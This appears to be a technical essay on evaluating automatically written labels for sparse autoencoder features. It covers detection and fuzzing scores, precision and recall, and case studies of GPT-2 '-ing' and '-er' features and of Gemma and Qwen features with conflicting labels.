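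Detection asks an easier question. The scorer sees the label and several unmarked snippets, and decides for each snippet whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are between marks, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. Both tests need snippets for which the right answer is "no", which researchers call negatives. The score for either test can be balanced accuracy:

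balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers on snippets where the right answer is "yes", and the true negative rate is the same for "no". Guessing gives 0.5. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* uses this formula, with ten snippets from each tenth of the activation range and 100 negatives.

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. One GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia is labelled as the word "of" in titles such as "Prince of Darkness". If the label were only "the word 'of'", the scorer would still do well at fuzzing, because the correct marks are on "of" and randomly placed ones usually are not. It would do worse at detection, because many of the negatives also contain "of". With the label "fantasy titles", the scorer might pick out the right snippets but not the right token. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend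 both tests.

Cost is another reason to prefer detection and fuzzing to simulation. With Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 snippets per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. They estimate that simulation costs $3,600 if the scorer can process all the tokens at once and $18,700 if it has to process them one by one.

They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels on 700 snippets. Fuzzing scores correlated best with the ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The raters judged how well a label described a given snippet, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the active tokens. They could therefore mark down a label that missed part of the pattern, but it is less clear that they would mark one down for being too broad.

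EleutherAI's blog post gives a reason for caution about fuzzing. The researchers read through individual cases and found that the scorer failed badly on snippets with incorrect marks. These snippets came from text on which the feature fired, but with the marks moved to random other tokens, so the scorer had to reject the position of the marks rather than the text. Neuronpedia instead places random marks in text on which the feature is silent. Judging the marks should be easier for a suffix label such as "-ing", since the scorer can reject any mark on a word without that suffix.

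### Precision and recall in a worked example

A label can be too narrow or too broad. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that fit the label, and precision is the share of tokens fitting the label on which the feature fires. A score that mostly measures recall will favour labels that are too broad.

Take an invented feature that fires on 100 tokens in a sample of 100,000. Of these, 60 are progressive verbs, and the other 40 are nouns and adjectives such as "building" and "interesting". The sample contains 150 progressive verbs in total. For the label "progressive verbs":

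recall = 60 / 100 = 0.60

precision = 60 / 150 = 0.40

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / (0.60 + 0.40) = 0.48

F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Here it is low because the feature does not fire on 90 of the progressive verbs and fires 40 times on other words.

A detection test can make the label look much better. Suppose each "-ing" word is in its own snippet and the scorer applies the label perfectly. It answers "yes" for 60 of the 100 activating snippets, so the true positive rate is 0.60. If none of the random negatives contains a progressive verb, it answers "no" to all of them, so the true negative rate is 1 and the balanced accuracy is 0.80. An ordinary random draw comes close to this when snippets are 32 tokens long, because only 90 of the sample's roughly 3,000 non-activating snippets contain a progressive verb. A draw of 100 negatives would include about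 three of them, which would lower the score to about 0.79.

A second label, "words ending in -ing", makes the problem clearer. Suppose the sample contains 400 of these words, including the 150 progressive verbs. The feature fires on 100 of the 400 and on no other words in the sample, so this label has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.25.

| Measure | "Progressive verbs" | "Words ending in -ing" |
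|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Detection, negatives without any "-ing" word | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Detection, negatives with an "-ing" word | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Detection, negatives with a progressive verb | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The broader label gets a perfect score with easy negatives, even though the feature doesn't activate on three quarters of the words the label covers. Its score falls to chance when every negative contains an "-ing" word. The narrower label then does better because the "-ing" word in 210 of the 300 available negatives is a noun or adjective rather than a progressive verb, and the scorer correctly rejects those negatives.

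The last row uses negatives that all fit the label "progressive verbs". The scorer gets every one wrong, and accuracy falls to 0.30. This exposes the error, but the number means little, because even a nearly perfect label would fail on negatives chosen only from its mistakes. To measure how common the mistakes are, a researcher can collect text that fits the label, whether or not the feature fires on it, and calculate the fraction on which it fires. That fraction is the label's precision, which is 0.40 here.

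Simulation has the same weakness. If the feature always fires with the same strength and the scorer predicts that strength for every progressive verb, the correlation over the whole sample is 0.49. With the same feature and label, it rises to 0.77 on a test set of the 100 activating snippets and 100 random ones without progressive verbs.

Random negatives are more likely to show that a label is too broad when the labelled pattern is common. Ordinary English has more "-ing" words than this sample, so random snippets would reveal the problem with the broad label more often. They would rarely do so for an overly broad label about an uncommon word.

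### Harder negatives and better labels

Gao and colleagues describe such a case, found by Bills and colleagues, in which a neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored highly. Most random text contains no "stop", so it rarely reveals that the neuron doesn't fire when "stop" follows other words. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

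Neuron to Graph replaces the English label with a pattern that a program can check with little compute. It starts with text on which the feature fires and removes tokens from the beginning for as long as the feature keeps at least half its activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time to find out which are necessary. For the "stop" neuron, this should preserve the "don't" that the broad label leaves out.

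One autoencoder feature fired on text with words such as "pranks", "Prankster" and "Wine Puns", and its pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Another feature fired in strings of digits and codes, and its pattern had a precision and recall of about 0.05. The patterns consist of particular tokens and gaps, so they suit token features well. They can express "plural noun" only by listing plural nouns, so a low recall for a grammatical feature might only reflect this limit.

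EleutherAI tested English labels using negative examples that activate neighbouring features, meaning those whose directions are most similar to the feature's own. If a larger autoencoder has split a general "-ing" feature into several specific ones, text that activates one of them is a difficult negative for another. Two neighbouring features can also fire on the same text, so the method needs an extra check. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this overlap and put the results in an appendix.

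In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead choose negative sentences by similarity. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and overlook features that respond to several unrelated things, and they report that close negatives are better at showing that a label is wrong. They also propose more structured labels. For instance, a feature that fires on progressive verbs and on "s" after a number would need a label with two parts.

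In another approach, EleutherAI's generation test, a language model receives only the label and writes ten new passages that should activate the feature. For the invented feature above, about four in ten passages with a progressive verb would activate it if they resembled the original sample. For a significant fraction of 300 GPT-2 feature labels, none of the passages activated the feature. This may be because the label is poor or because the model wrote poor passages. The test can also miss part of a pattern. For instance, a model asked for examples of "stop" might write "don't stop" every time and never "won't stop".

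Written examples can also help to correct a label. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 wrote possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then revised the explanation after seeing the activations. For "progressive verbs", useful counterexamples would include "a tall building" and "king", as well as progressive verbs in many contexts. The label would need to be broader if the feature fired on "building" as a noun, and narrower if it did not fire on most verbs after "was".

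Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, combine model-written counterexamples with a test that inserts individual tokens into text and measures whether the feature responds. For a supposed progressive-verb feature, the test would insert "ing" where it cannot be a verb ending. A strong activation there would count against the grammatical label.

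All of these tests concern the text that activates a feature. Paulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, *Rigorously assessing natural language explanations of neurons*, which found that the usual scores do not capture how well an explanation predicts the effect of changing a neuron's activation. A label with perfect precision and recall could therefore still leave out how the feature affects the model's prediction of the next token.

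### Tests that need no label

A low score may mean that the feature has no clear pattern, or that the explainer failed to describe it. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the standard methods make these two causes hard to separate. Intruder detection tests the feature without a label. A judge sees several snippets on which the feature fires and one on which it does not, and has to pick the odd one out. With five snippets in total, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

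If the judge usually finds the intruder, the active snippets have something recognisable in common. However, a random intruder with no "-ing" word would be equally easy to find whether the feature responds to a token, a word ending or a grammatical form. An intruder containing "king" would be more informative, because the judge could identify it only by noticing that the other snippets all contained verbs. Even a clear pattern does not guarantee that the autoencoder has learned something meaningful, because random baselines performed competitively with trained autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

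EleutherAI tests token features more directly. It selects features whose strongest 80% of activations fall on at most 20 different tokens. It then puts each of those tokens into two sequences, each with 19 random tokens, and counts how often the feature still fires. In a sample of 1,000 features from GPT-2, a substantial share of those in early layers kept firing among the random tokens.

When the words around "ing" are random, a feature for progressive verbs should mostly stop firing, while a feature for the token "ing" should keep firing. A word-ending feature might keep firing too, so this test, like the one with lone tokens, would need other tokens with the same ending to tell the two apart.

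## Two GPT-2 features labelled "-ing" and "-er"

Neuronpedia's page for feature 18298 shows the line "No Known Activations" where it should show snippets on which the feature fires. So does its page for feature 9597, an "-er" feature from the layer 5 autoencoder in the same set. Readers can therefore only infer whether these labels are accurate from the promoted tokens, the activation density and the labels themselves.

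The labels give some indirect evidence of when the features fire, because the explainers worked from lists of tokens and activations. Both labels for feature 18298 suggest that the snippets mostly showed "ing" at the end of verbs, but a feature that just detects the token "ing" could also produce such snippets.

### What can follow "ing"

The promoted tokens look meaningless on their own but make sense as continuations. For example, "redients" completes "ingredients" if the token before it is "ing". Whether a token can come straight after "ing" depends on the order of the tokeniser's merges. AIDungeon's *GPT 3 Encoder*, a JavaScript version of GPT-2's tokeniser, applies these merges separately to each run of letters.

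The tokeniser's fourth merge is "in" and its 23rd is "ing", and no other merge before the 23rd can take a letter from "ing". The tokeniser therefore always joins these three lower-case letters, even across a morpheme boundary. In "Leningrad", which consists of "Lenin" and "grad", it joins the "g" to "in" before it can build "grad".

Seven of the ten most promoted tokens for feature 18298 complete a recognisable word or name in this way:

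| Promoted token | Score | Word it completes | What "ing" is in that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| redients | 1.28 | ingredients | The start of the stem |
| tons | 1.20 | Wellingtons | Part of a name |
| lass | 1.08 | isinglass | Part of the stem |
| roup | 0.84 | ingroup | "In" plus the first letter of "group" |
| hetti | 0.84 | Ferlinghetti | Part of a surname |
| rad | 0.84 | Leningrad | The end of "Lenin" plus the first letter of "grad" |
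| uez | 0.83 | Dominguez | Part of a surname |

The table leaves out "lasses" and "hoff", which complete no familiar word after "ing". It also leaves out "ham" (0.93), as in "Nottingham", because such place names are common enough that the vocabulary probably has a token "ingham", and the tokeniser would then never leave "ing" and "ham" side by side. Later merges could also join the pieces of some words in the table, so the spelling shows only that a pair is possible.

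None of the seven words is a verb, and "ing" is not a suffix in any of them. Swapping the lists roughly tests whether English has enough names to complete almost any fragment. Of the ten tokens that feature 9597 promotes most, only "lass" completes a familiar word after "ing", and it is on both lists.

The token pair "ing" and "redients" is rare in ordinary text. Neuronpedia's page for a GPT-2 feature about cooking lists " ingredients", " Ingredients" and "Ingredients" as single tokens, alongside "redients". It does not list lower-case "ingredients" without a leading space, which suggests that the vocabulary has no such token. If so, the pair would occur where no space comes before the word, as in "(ingredients" or "non-ingredients".

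A rare pair can still come top, because what matters is how much more likely a token becomes after "ing". To predict the next token from the current one, a model has to shift each token's score by about

log [P(next | current) / P(next)]

Suppose that "ing" makes up 0.1% of tokens and that 90% of all occurrences of "redients" follow it. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, and its natural logarithm is 6.8. If " the" makes up 4% of all tokens and 8% of those after "ing", its ratio is only 2, and the logarithm is 0.7. This invented example shows why a feature for a fragment would promote rare remainders instead of the words that most often come next.

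Promoting "redients" would not help a feature for progressive verbs, because such a feature would also have to fire on whole tokens such as " going" and " eating", which "redients" almost never follows. The promoted tokens therefore fit the fragment much better than the verb form.

### What the density rules out

If a feature fires on a share d of tokens and a label describes a share q, the feature can fire on at most d/q of the tokens the label describes. This limits the label's precision. The feature's density is 0.049%, so if words with the suffix "-ing" make up only 1% of tokens, a cautious figure for English, the precision of GPT-3.5 Turbo's label cannot exceed 4.9%. If progressive verbs make up 0.3%, the limit for GPT-4o mini's label is about 16%. Both labels are too broad, whatever the feature's top examples were.

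A token feature would be expected to have a low density, since GPT-2 has single tokens for common "-ing" words and uses a separate "ing" token only in rarer ones. A low density would also fit a narrow grammatical feature, such as one for progressive verbs in a particular kind of sentence. The density is ordinary for this set of autoencoders. Joseph Bloom's post announcing them, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, describes a good autoencoder as one in which most features have densities between roughly 0.001% and 0.1%.

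### Feature 9597 and the ending "-er"

GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled feature 9597 "the suffixes '-er' and '-est' in comparative and superlative forms", while GPT-4o mini wrote "words that end in the suffix 'er'". Unlike the first label, the second includes "teacher" and excludes "fastest".

The tokeniser treats "er" less uniformly than "ing". "Er" is the eighth merge, but "he" is the third and "re" the fifth, and either can claim the "e" or the "r" first. This is why " Farther" ends in the token "her". Four of the ten most promoted tokens complete a familiar word after "er":

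- "rors" (0.95) completes "errors" and "terrors"
- "usalem" (0.87) completes "Jerusalem"
- "ience" (0.83) completes "experience"
- "ange" (0.82) completes "derange"

The other six, including the top token "lein" (0.96), do not clearly complete a word. In ordinary text, " errors", " Jerusalem" and " experience" are single tokens, so here too the pairs occur mainly with unusual spacing or in rarer words. The piece before the promoted token may also be longer than "er", such as "exper" or "Jer".

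"Er" is not a comparative ending or a suffix for a person in any of these words, which again favours a reading based on spelling. The evidence is weaker than for "-ing", because only four of the ten match and the swapped list does nearly as well if surnames count ("tons" completes "Pembertons", and "hoff" completes "Meyerhoff").

The "-est" part of the label is harder to assess. If the top snippets given to GPT-3.5 Turbo included superlatives, the feature cannot be a token feature for "er". But the snippets may have included only comparatives like "taller", and GPT-3.5 Turbo may have added "superlative" because the terms "comparative" and "superlative" usually appear together. None of the top ten tokens completes a word after "est", as "imate" would complete "estimate", which is slight evidence against the "-est" part.

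The density of 0.047% is too low for a label that covers all words ending in "er". These include "after", "over" and "other" and make up at least 1% of English text, so the label would have a precision below 5%. Comparatives and superlatives are much rarer, so the density does not rule out a label that covers only them.

### The same ending in another layer and another model

Feature 549 comes from a separate autoencoder that Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small to study feature splitting. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "words with the suffix '-ing'". Feature 16253 comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and reads the activations after layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini labelled it "words ending with the suffix 'ing'".

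| Feature | Model and layer | Density | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18298 | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 0.049% | redients (1.28), tons (1.20), lass (1.08) |
| 549 | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 0.031% | redients (1.27), tons (1.21), lass (1.17) |
| 16253 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 3 | 0.132% | ing (2.95), ING (2.39), ting (1.42) |

Eight of the ten most promoted tokens on Neuronpedia's page for feature 549 are also in the top ten for feature 18298. One of the other two is "hai", which completes "Qinghai", the Chinese province. Two autoencoders trained on different layers thus found nearly the same direction, so the list is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Feature 549's lower density could mean that it is narrower, but differences in training could also explain it.

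Neuronpedia's page for the Gemma feature shows a different pattern. The feature promotes "ing" and tokens that contain it, such as "ning", "ings" and "Ing", but no remainders like "redients". The feature may fire on "ing" and have a direction that still resembles that token's input vector. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token, so such a direction would give "ing" a high score. Alternatively, the feature may fire on stems and help to predict "ing". The first explanation is more likely because the feature is in an early layer, but the two would need different labels, and we would need the activations to tell which is correct.

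### How much promoted tokens can show

EleutherAI describes a feature's top promoted tokens as capturing its causal effects. Even if that is accurate despite the skipped layers, the tokens describe what happens after the feature fires. In Bloom's autoencoders, the encoder determines when feature 18298 fires, but the promoted tokens come entirely from the decoder, which has separate weights.

This is compatible with a feature that fires on "ing" only when it ends a verb. All "ing" tokens probably share a large component in their activation vectors. A feature that helps to rebuild some of those vectors would include the shared component in its direction, and would therefore promote "redients" even if it never fired in "(ingredients". The promoted tokens are good evidence that the direction contains the fragment "ing", but weak evidence about where the feature fires.

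Hugging Face's implementation of GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output by default, so a token can score highly because its input vector resembles the feature's direction, not because the model predicts it next. This could explain why "lass" appears on the lists for both "-ing" and "-er", but it explains the rest of the "-ing" list less well. If this resemblance alone were responsible, "ing" and "ting" should be at the top, as they are for the Gemma feature.

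Feature 18298 is probably a feature for the fragment "ing", perhaps limited to certain contexts. Feature 9597 may be the equivalent for "er", but the tokens it promotes don't rule out a feature for comparatives.

### A word list that would settle the labels

Bloom published the autoencoders' weights, so anyone can run chosen texts through GPT-2 and record how strongly a feature activates. That would be more informative than restoring the missing snippets, since he warns in his post that top-activating examples can be very misleading.

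The list needs a verb that the tokeniser always splits before "ing". A hyphen guarantees the split because it ends the run of letters. In "She is OK-ing", the last run is "ing" alone, which is always token 278. The table gives the predicted response at the piece in the second column.

| Text | Piece to measure | Token feature for "ing" | Word-ending feature for "-ing" | Feature for progressive verbs |
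|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is going | " going" | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| She is OK-ing | "ing" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The OK-ing | "ing" | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| They sold the building | " building" | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| They saw the king | " king" | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| They bought ingredients | " ingredients" | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| non-ingredients | "ing" | Fires | Fires | Silent |

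In the last row, the feature responds to "ing" before the model has processed "redients", so a word-ending feature cannot depend on whether the word continues. Taken literally, GPT-3.5 Turbo's label implies a fourth pattern, in which a feature for the suffix "-ing" fires on "going", "building" and both uses of "OK-ing", but not on "king" or "ingredients".

For feature 9597, the list has to separate the spelling "er" from comparison:

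| Text | Piece to measure | Token feature for "er" | Word-ending feature for "-er" | Feature for comparatives and superlatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They walked farther | " farther" | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| A keen DIY-er | "er" | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| She drank the water | " water" | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| She was the fastest | " fastest" | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| It got worse | " worse" | Silent | Silent | Fires |

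Each row would need many words, because a feature can respond to a single word for reasons specific to that word. The strength of each response also matters, because a weak response to " king" alongside a strong one to "ing" may be interference between overlapping directions.

The results may also match none of the columns. If feature 18298 fired in "She is OK-ing" but not on " going" or in "The OK-ing", it would depend on both the token and the grammar. Its label would have to be something like "the separate token 'ing' at the end of a progressive verb", which is narrower than either explainer's label.

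## Gemma and Qwen features with conflicting labels

The labels of the two GPT-2 features differ mainly in how many words they cover. Some features of newer models have labels that describe quite different kinds of pattern. One example is feature 2220, from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 features for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B-IT, the version of the model that Google trained to follow instructions. Neuronpedia lists three labels for it:

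- "words that are related to emotional or experiential states" (GPT-4o mini)
- "ending in 'ary', 'ory', 'ity', 'edy', or 'ery'" (Gemini 2.0 Flash)
- "words ending in ity, ary, ory" (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite)

None of these labels has a score, and the page shows no activating snippets. The promoted tokens fit the endings better, since all ten listed end in "y" and none names an emotion. The top three are "ry" (0.87), "ety" (0.87) and "tory" (0.85).

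The labels could still describe the same snippets. "Misery", "anxiety", "tragedy" and "curiosity" all name emotions or experiences, and all have endings of this kind. If the feature fired most strongly on such words, GPT-4o mini could have described their meaning and the Gemini models their spelling. Testing the feature on words with only the endings, such as "battery" and "library", and words with only the meaning, such as "grief" and "anger", would show which property it responds to.

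The feature's density is 1.69%, or about 53,000 firings in a sample of 3.1 million tokens. This high density limits the recall of a label, whereas the low density of the GPT-2 features limited precision. A label that covers a share q of all tokens can account for at most q/d of the firings of a feature with density d. If words for emotional and experiential states made up 0.5% of tokens, they could account for at most 30% of this feature's firings. The endings could account for more, because they also occur in common words such as "very", "every", "city" and "story".

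### The explainer or the evidence

GPT-4o mini labelled feature 2220 from lists of tokens and their activations (*oai_token-act-pair*). Both Gemini models used *np_acts-logits-general*, which adds the tokens the feature promotes and the tokens that follow each peak activation. The labels could conflict because the models differ or because they received different information.

Two explainer models can give the same feature conflicting labels even when they use the same method. Neuronpedia has two labels for the Gemma 2 2B feature with the example "non-consecutively". Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con", and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The example comes from a sentence about a study population, so Gemini 2.0 Flash described the word fragment and GPT-4.1 nano described the subject of the text.

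Changing the labelling method can also be enough to produce conflicting labels. Feature 10574 of Gemma 2 2B belongs to a transcoder, a network built like a sparse autoencoder but trained to predict the output of a layer's block of neurons from the block's input. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled this feature twice. On Neuronpedia, one label describes the feature as responding to suffixes and the other as predicting one.

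| Feature | Explainer | Method | Label, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gemma 2 2B, layer 0) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | np_max-act-logits | "con" |
| 1 | GPT-4.1 nano | np_max-act-logits | "science/tech" |
| 10574 (Gemma 2 2B, layer 21) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | oai_token-act-pair | Words ending in "ed", "ing", "ness" or other suffixes |
| 10574 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | np_max-act-logits | Say "the ending -ness" |
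| 2220 (Gemma 2 9B-IT, layer 9) | GPT-4o mini | oai_token-act-pair | Emotional or experiential states |
| 2220 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | np_acts-logits-general | Endings such as "ary" and "ory" |

For feature 2220, the explainer and the method changed together, so the page doesn't show which change made the labels conflict, though the wording gives a small hint. Gemini 2.0 Flash named "edy" and "ery", which are among the ten promoted tokens, but also "ary" and "ity", which are not. It must have found those two in the snippets or guessed them from the others.

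Two more labels, one by GPT-4o mini with *np_acts-logits-general* and one by a Gemini model with *oai_token-act-pair*, would help explain the disagreement. If GPT-4o mini switched to describing word endings once it had the promoted tokens, the disagreement would more likely come from the evidence given to the explainers than from the choice of model. Each combination would need several runs, since an explainer can word its answer differently each time. Even then, the comparison would not show which label is right.

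Some researchers use agreement between explainers as a substitute for a known correct answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a system for checking labels and applied it to 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, each with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The system divides the labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings and computes

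consensus = (1/N) Σ w_k (E_k − 1)/(N − 1)

Here N is the number of explainers, and E_k is the number with phrases in group k. Each explainer's phrases share a weight of 1, and w_k is the total weight of the phrases in group k. If each label of feature 2220 counts as one phrase, the group for endings has two explainers and a weight of 2, so it contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1. The label about emotions is alone in its group and contributes 0. The consensus is therefore 1/3.

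That agreement is weaker than it looks because two Gemini models produced it using the same method. Kim and colleagues recognise that explainers can share biases, so they also use detection scores, fuzzing scores and human judgement. Their "Missed Syntax" category covers labels that leave out a surface pattern such as a suffix, which they classify as a failure of the explainer. However, their three explainers also received different inputs, so a missing suffix could equally result from the input an explainer received.

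### Stems or endings

Feature 368 is one of about 131,000 features in an autoencoder for layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B. On Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled it "word endings", while OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that it fires on fragments of content words, "meaningful word stems or prefixes". The two labels seem to describe opposite ends of a word.

Both labels could be right, but about different tokens. The o4-mini label comes from the *oai_token-act-pair* method, while Gemini was also given the token after each activation peak. If the feature fires on "dram" when "atized" comes next, it fires on a stem, and the next token is an ending.

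The suppressed tokens fit a feature that fires in the middle of a word. Nine of the ten are English words that often open a sentence, including "There" (−1.98), "In" (−1.64) and "Another" (−1.56), and these are unlikely to come next while a word is unfinished. The promoted tokens fit less clearly. "Atized" (1.63) can complete a word, but the list also has an Egyptian hieroglyph, an arrow and two Spanish words.

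Neither label can be complete, because the feature is active on only 0.075% of tokens. If word fragments made up 5% of tokens, a label that covered all of them would have a precision of at most 1.5%. The feature must respond to something narrower, such as a particular group of stems or a particular kind of text.

### Firing on an ending or predicting it

GPT-4o mini wrote a third label for feature 10574, "words ending in 'ness' or 'ess'", which describes where the feature fires. Gemini's "say 'the ending -ness'" describes the token that comes next. The two labels may be compatible. Gemini's longer label lists "ed" and "ing", and "-ness" can follow both, as in "connectedness" and "willingness". The feature may fire on an adjective that ends in "-ed" or "-ing" and help to predict "ness".

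To test this, a researcher could compare "their connected" with "they are connected". The first could plausibly continue as "their connectedness", but "ness" is much less likely to follow the second. A feature for the adjective's ending should fire on "connected" in both phrases, while an output feature for "ness" should fire mainly in the first. Ablating the output feature in the first phrase should also lower the score of "ness", provided that the tokeniser splits "connectedness" before "ness".

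The promoted tokens reflect the spelling of "ness" more than its use as a suffix. The highest are "ess" (1.15), "nes" (0.97) and "ESS" (0.94), and the list also includes "ress" and "essor", as in "professor". The feature fires on 1.148% of tokens, which also counts against the "say" label. If "ness" came next after 0.1% of tokens, those places could account for at most 9% of the firings. The label may therefore describe only the strongest firings.

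An explainer can also miss a pattern in the promoted tokens. Feature 13396, from a layer 25 transcoder for the same model, has two labels by Gemini 2.0 Flash on Neuronpedia. One lists suffixes such as "-ene", "-ol" and "-ent" and the prefix "re-", and the other is "word parts". All ten promoted tokens end in "s", among them " Salts", " Pits", " Scripts" and "params". The method that produced "word parts" gives the explainer these tokens, but neither label mentions the "s". The feature is active on 15% of tokens, so it is unlikely to be specific to plurals, although its direction seems to promote them.

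Feature 1512, from layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B, has the similarly broad label "word suffixes" on Neuronpedia. It promotes "ly" (0.54), "ous" (0.47), "ian", "ic" and "al", and is active on 8.3% of tokens. Its autoencoder has about 65,000 features and, going by its name, keeps 100 active per token, so the average feature is active on about 0.15% of tokens, and feature 1512 is active more than 50 times as often. It may be a general feature for words that can take an ending, or for the endings themselves.

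One promoted token, shown on the page as a string of accented characters, decodes to the Chinese 性的, which ends adjectives such as 历史性的 ("historic"). This suggests that the feature promotes more than English spellings. The label "word suffixes" doesn't specify any of this, and it would also fit many other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) treats this problem as separate from accuracy, since a label can correctly describe what a feature responds to and still fail to identify the feature.

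Feature 44151 suppresses the endings named in its label. It belongs to a Gemma 2 2B cross-layer transcoder, which reads the activations at one layer and helps predict the outputs of several later ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the feature 'suffixes "-ly" and "-ually"' using a method that shows only where the feature fires. According to Neuronpedia, the tokens it suppresses most are "ly" (−2.00) and "ually" (−1.55).

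A likely reason is that Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output. The input vector for "ly" therefore tends to raise the score of "ly" as the next token, although one "ly" almost never follows another. A layer 0 feature that fires on "ly" and lowers its score would correct for this. The feature also suppresses "mente", the adverb ending in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so its direction is not limited to English spelling. Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar input vectors, which could explain the effect on "mente" even if the feature does not represent adverbs.

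### Labels written from effects

If a feature's effect differs from what it fires on, an explainer can write a label from the effect alone. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). VocabProj gives the explainer the 50 tokens that the feature promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random passages, sets the feature to a high value and records which tokens' scores change most on average. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the effect of the layers between the feature and the output.

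They compared these labels with ordinary ones from top-activating examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels for all the autoencoder features. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average.

The output test used steering, which means changing a feature's activation while the model generates text. The model wrote 12 short texts with the labelled feature steered and 12 with each of two random features steered. A judge then tried to identify the labelled feature's set from its label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

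Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that labels from examples generally did better on the input test, while labels from effects generally did better on the output test. In Gemma 2, combining the two kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points in both tests. GPT-2 Small follows the trend less closely. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed, for autoencoders trained on a layer's full activations and on the output of its neurons.

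| Evidence for the label | Full activations: input | Full activations: output | Neuron output: input | Neuron output: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| Examples and VocabProj | 59.6 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 38.1 |

On GPT-2's full activations, the labels written from effects had no advantage even in the output test. The three single methods are effectively tied there, since the margins of error are about 2.3 points. All the output scores are fairly close to chance.

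The input test would probably not show which label for feature 2220 is right, because both could pass. Gemini could write sentences about "anxiety" and "misery" for either label, and the unrelated sentences would not contain the emotions and would usually contain few of the endings. VocabProj has a different weakness for feature 44151. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it, so a label such as "adverb endings" would omit that the feature makes "ly" less likely.

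They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma 2 2B features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the label from effects was a more general version of the other, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear relation. This share may be higher among all features, since the comparison excluded those with a failed label.

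One feature that needed both descriptions fired mainly on text about business and competition, and promoted the concept of war. Together, the descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Descriptions of a suffix feature could combine in the same way. Feature 10574 might fire on certain adjectives and promote "ness", and feature 368 might fire on stems and promote their endings.

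Promoted tokens can also identify features that never fired in the text sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and built prompts from the tokens and labels from their two methods. The prompts activated 62% of the features for full activations and 9.1% of those for neuron output. In 73% of these cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough, as expected for token features that the sample had missed.

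### How the role changes with depth

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured input and output roles separately. Their input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and measure

S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering), where P = (1 − r/|V|) p

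P uses whichever of the 20 promoted tokens the model ranks highest. In the formula, r is that token's rank, p is its probability, and |V| is the vocabulary size. A high score means that the feature makes one of its promoted tokens likely.

They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model's layers, input scores were generally high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

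A layer 8 feature for "primary" shows why an input feature can still have odd effects. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified it, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to indicate that the token is present, and the model predicts what usually follows it. This resembles the GPT-2 "-ing" feature that promotes "redients".

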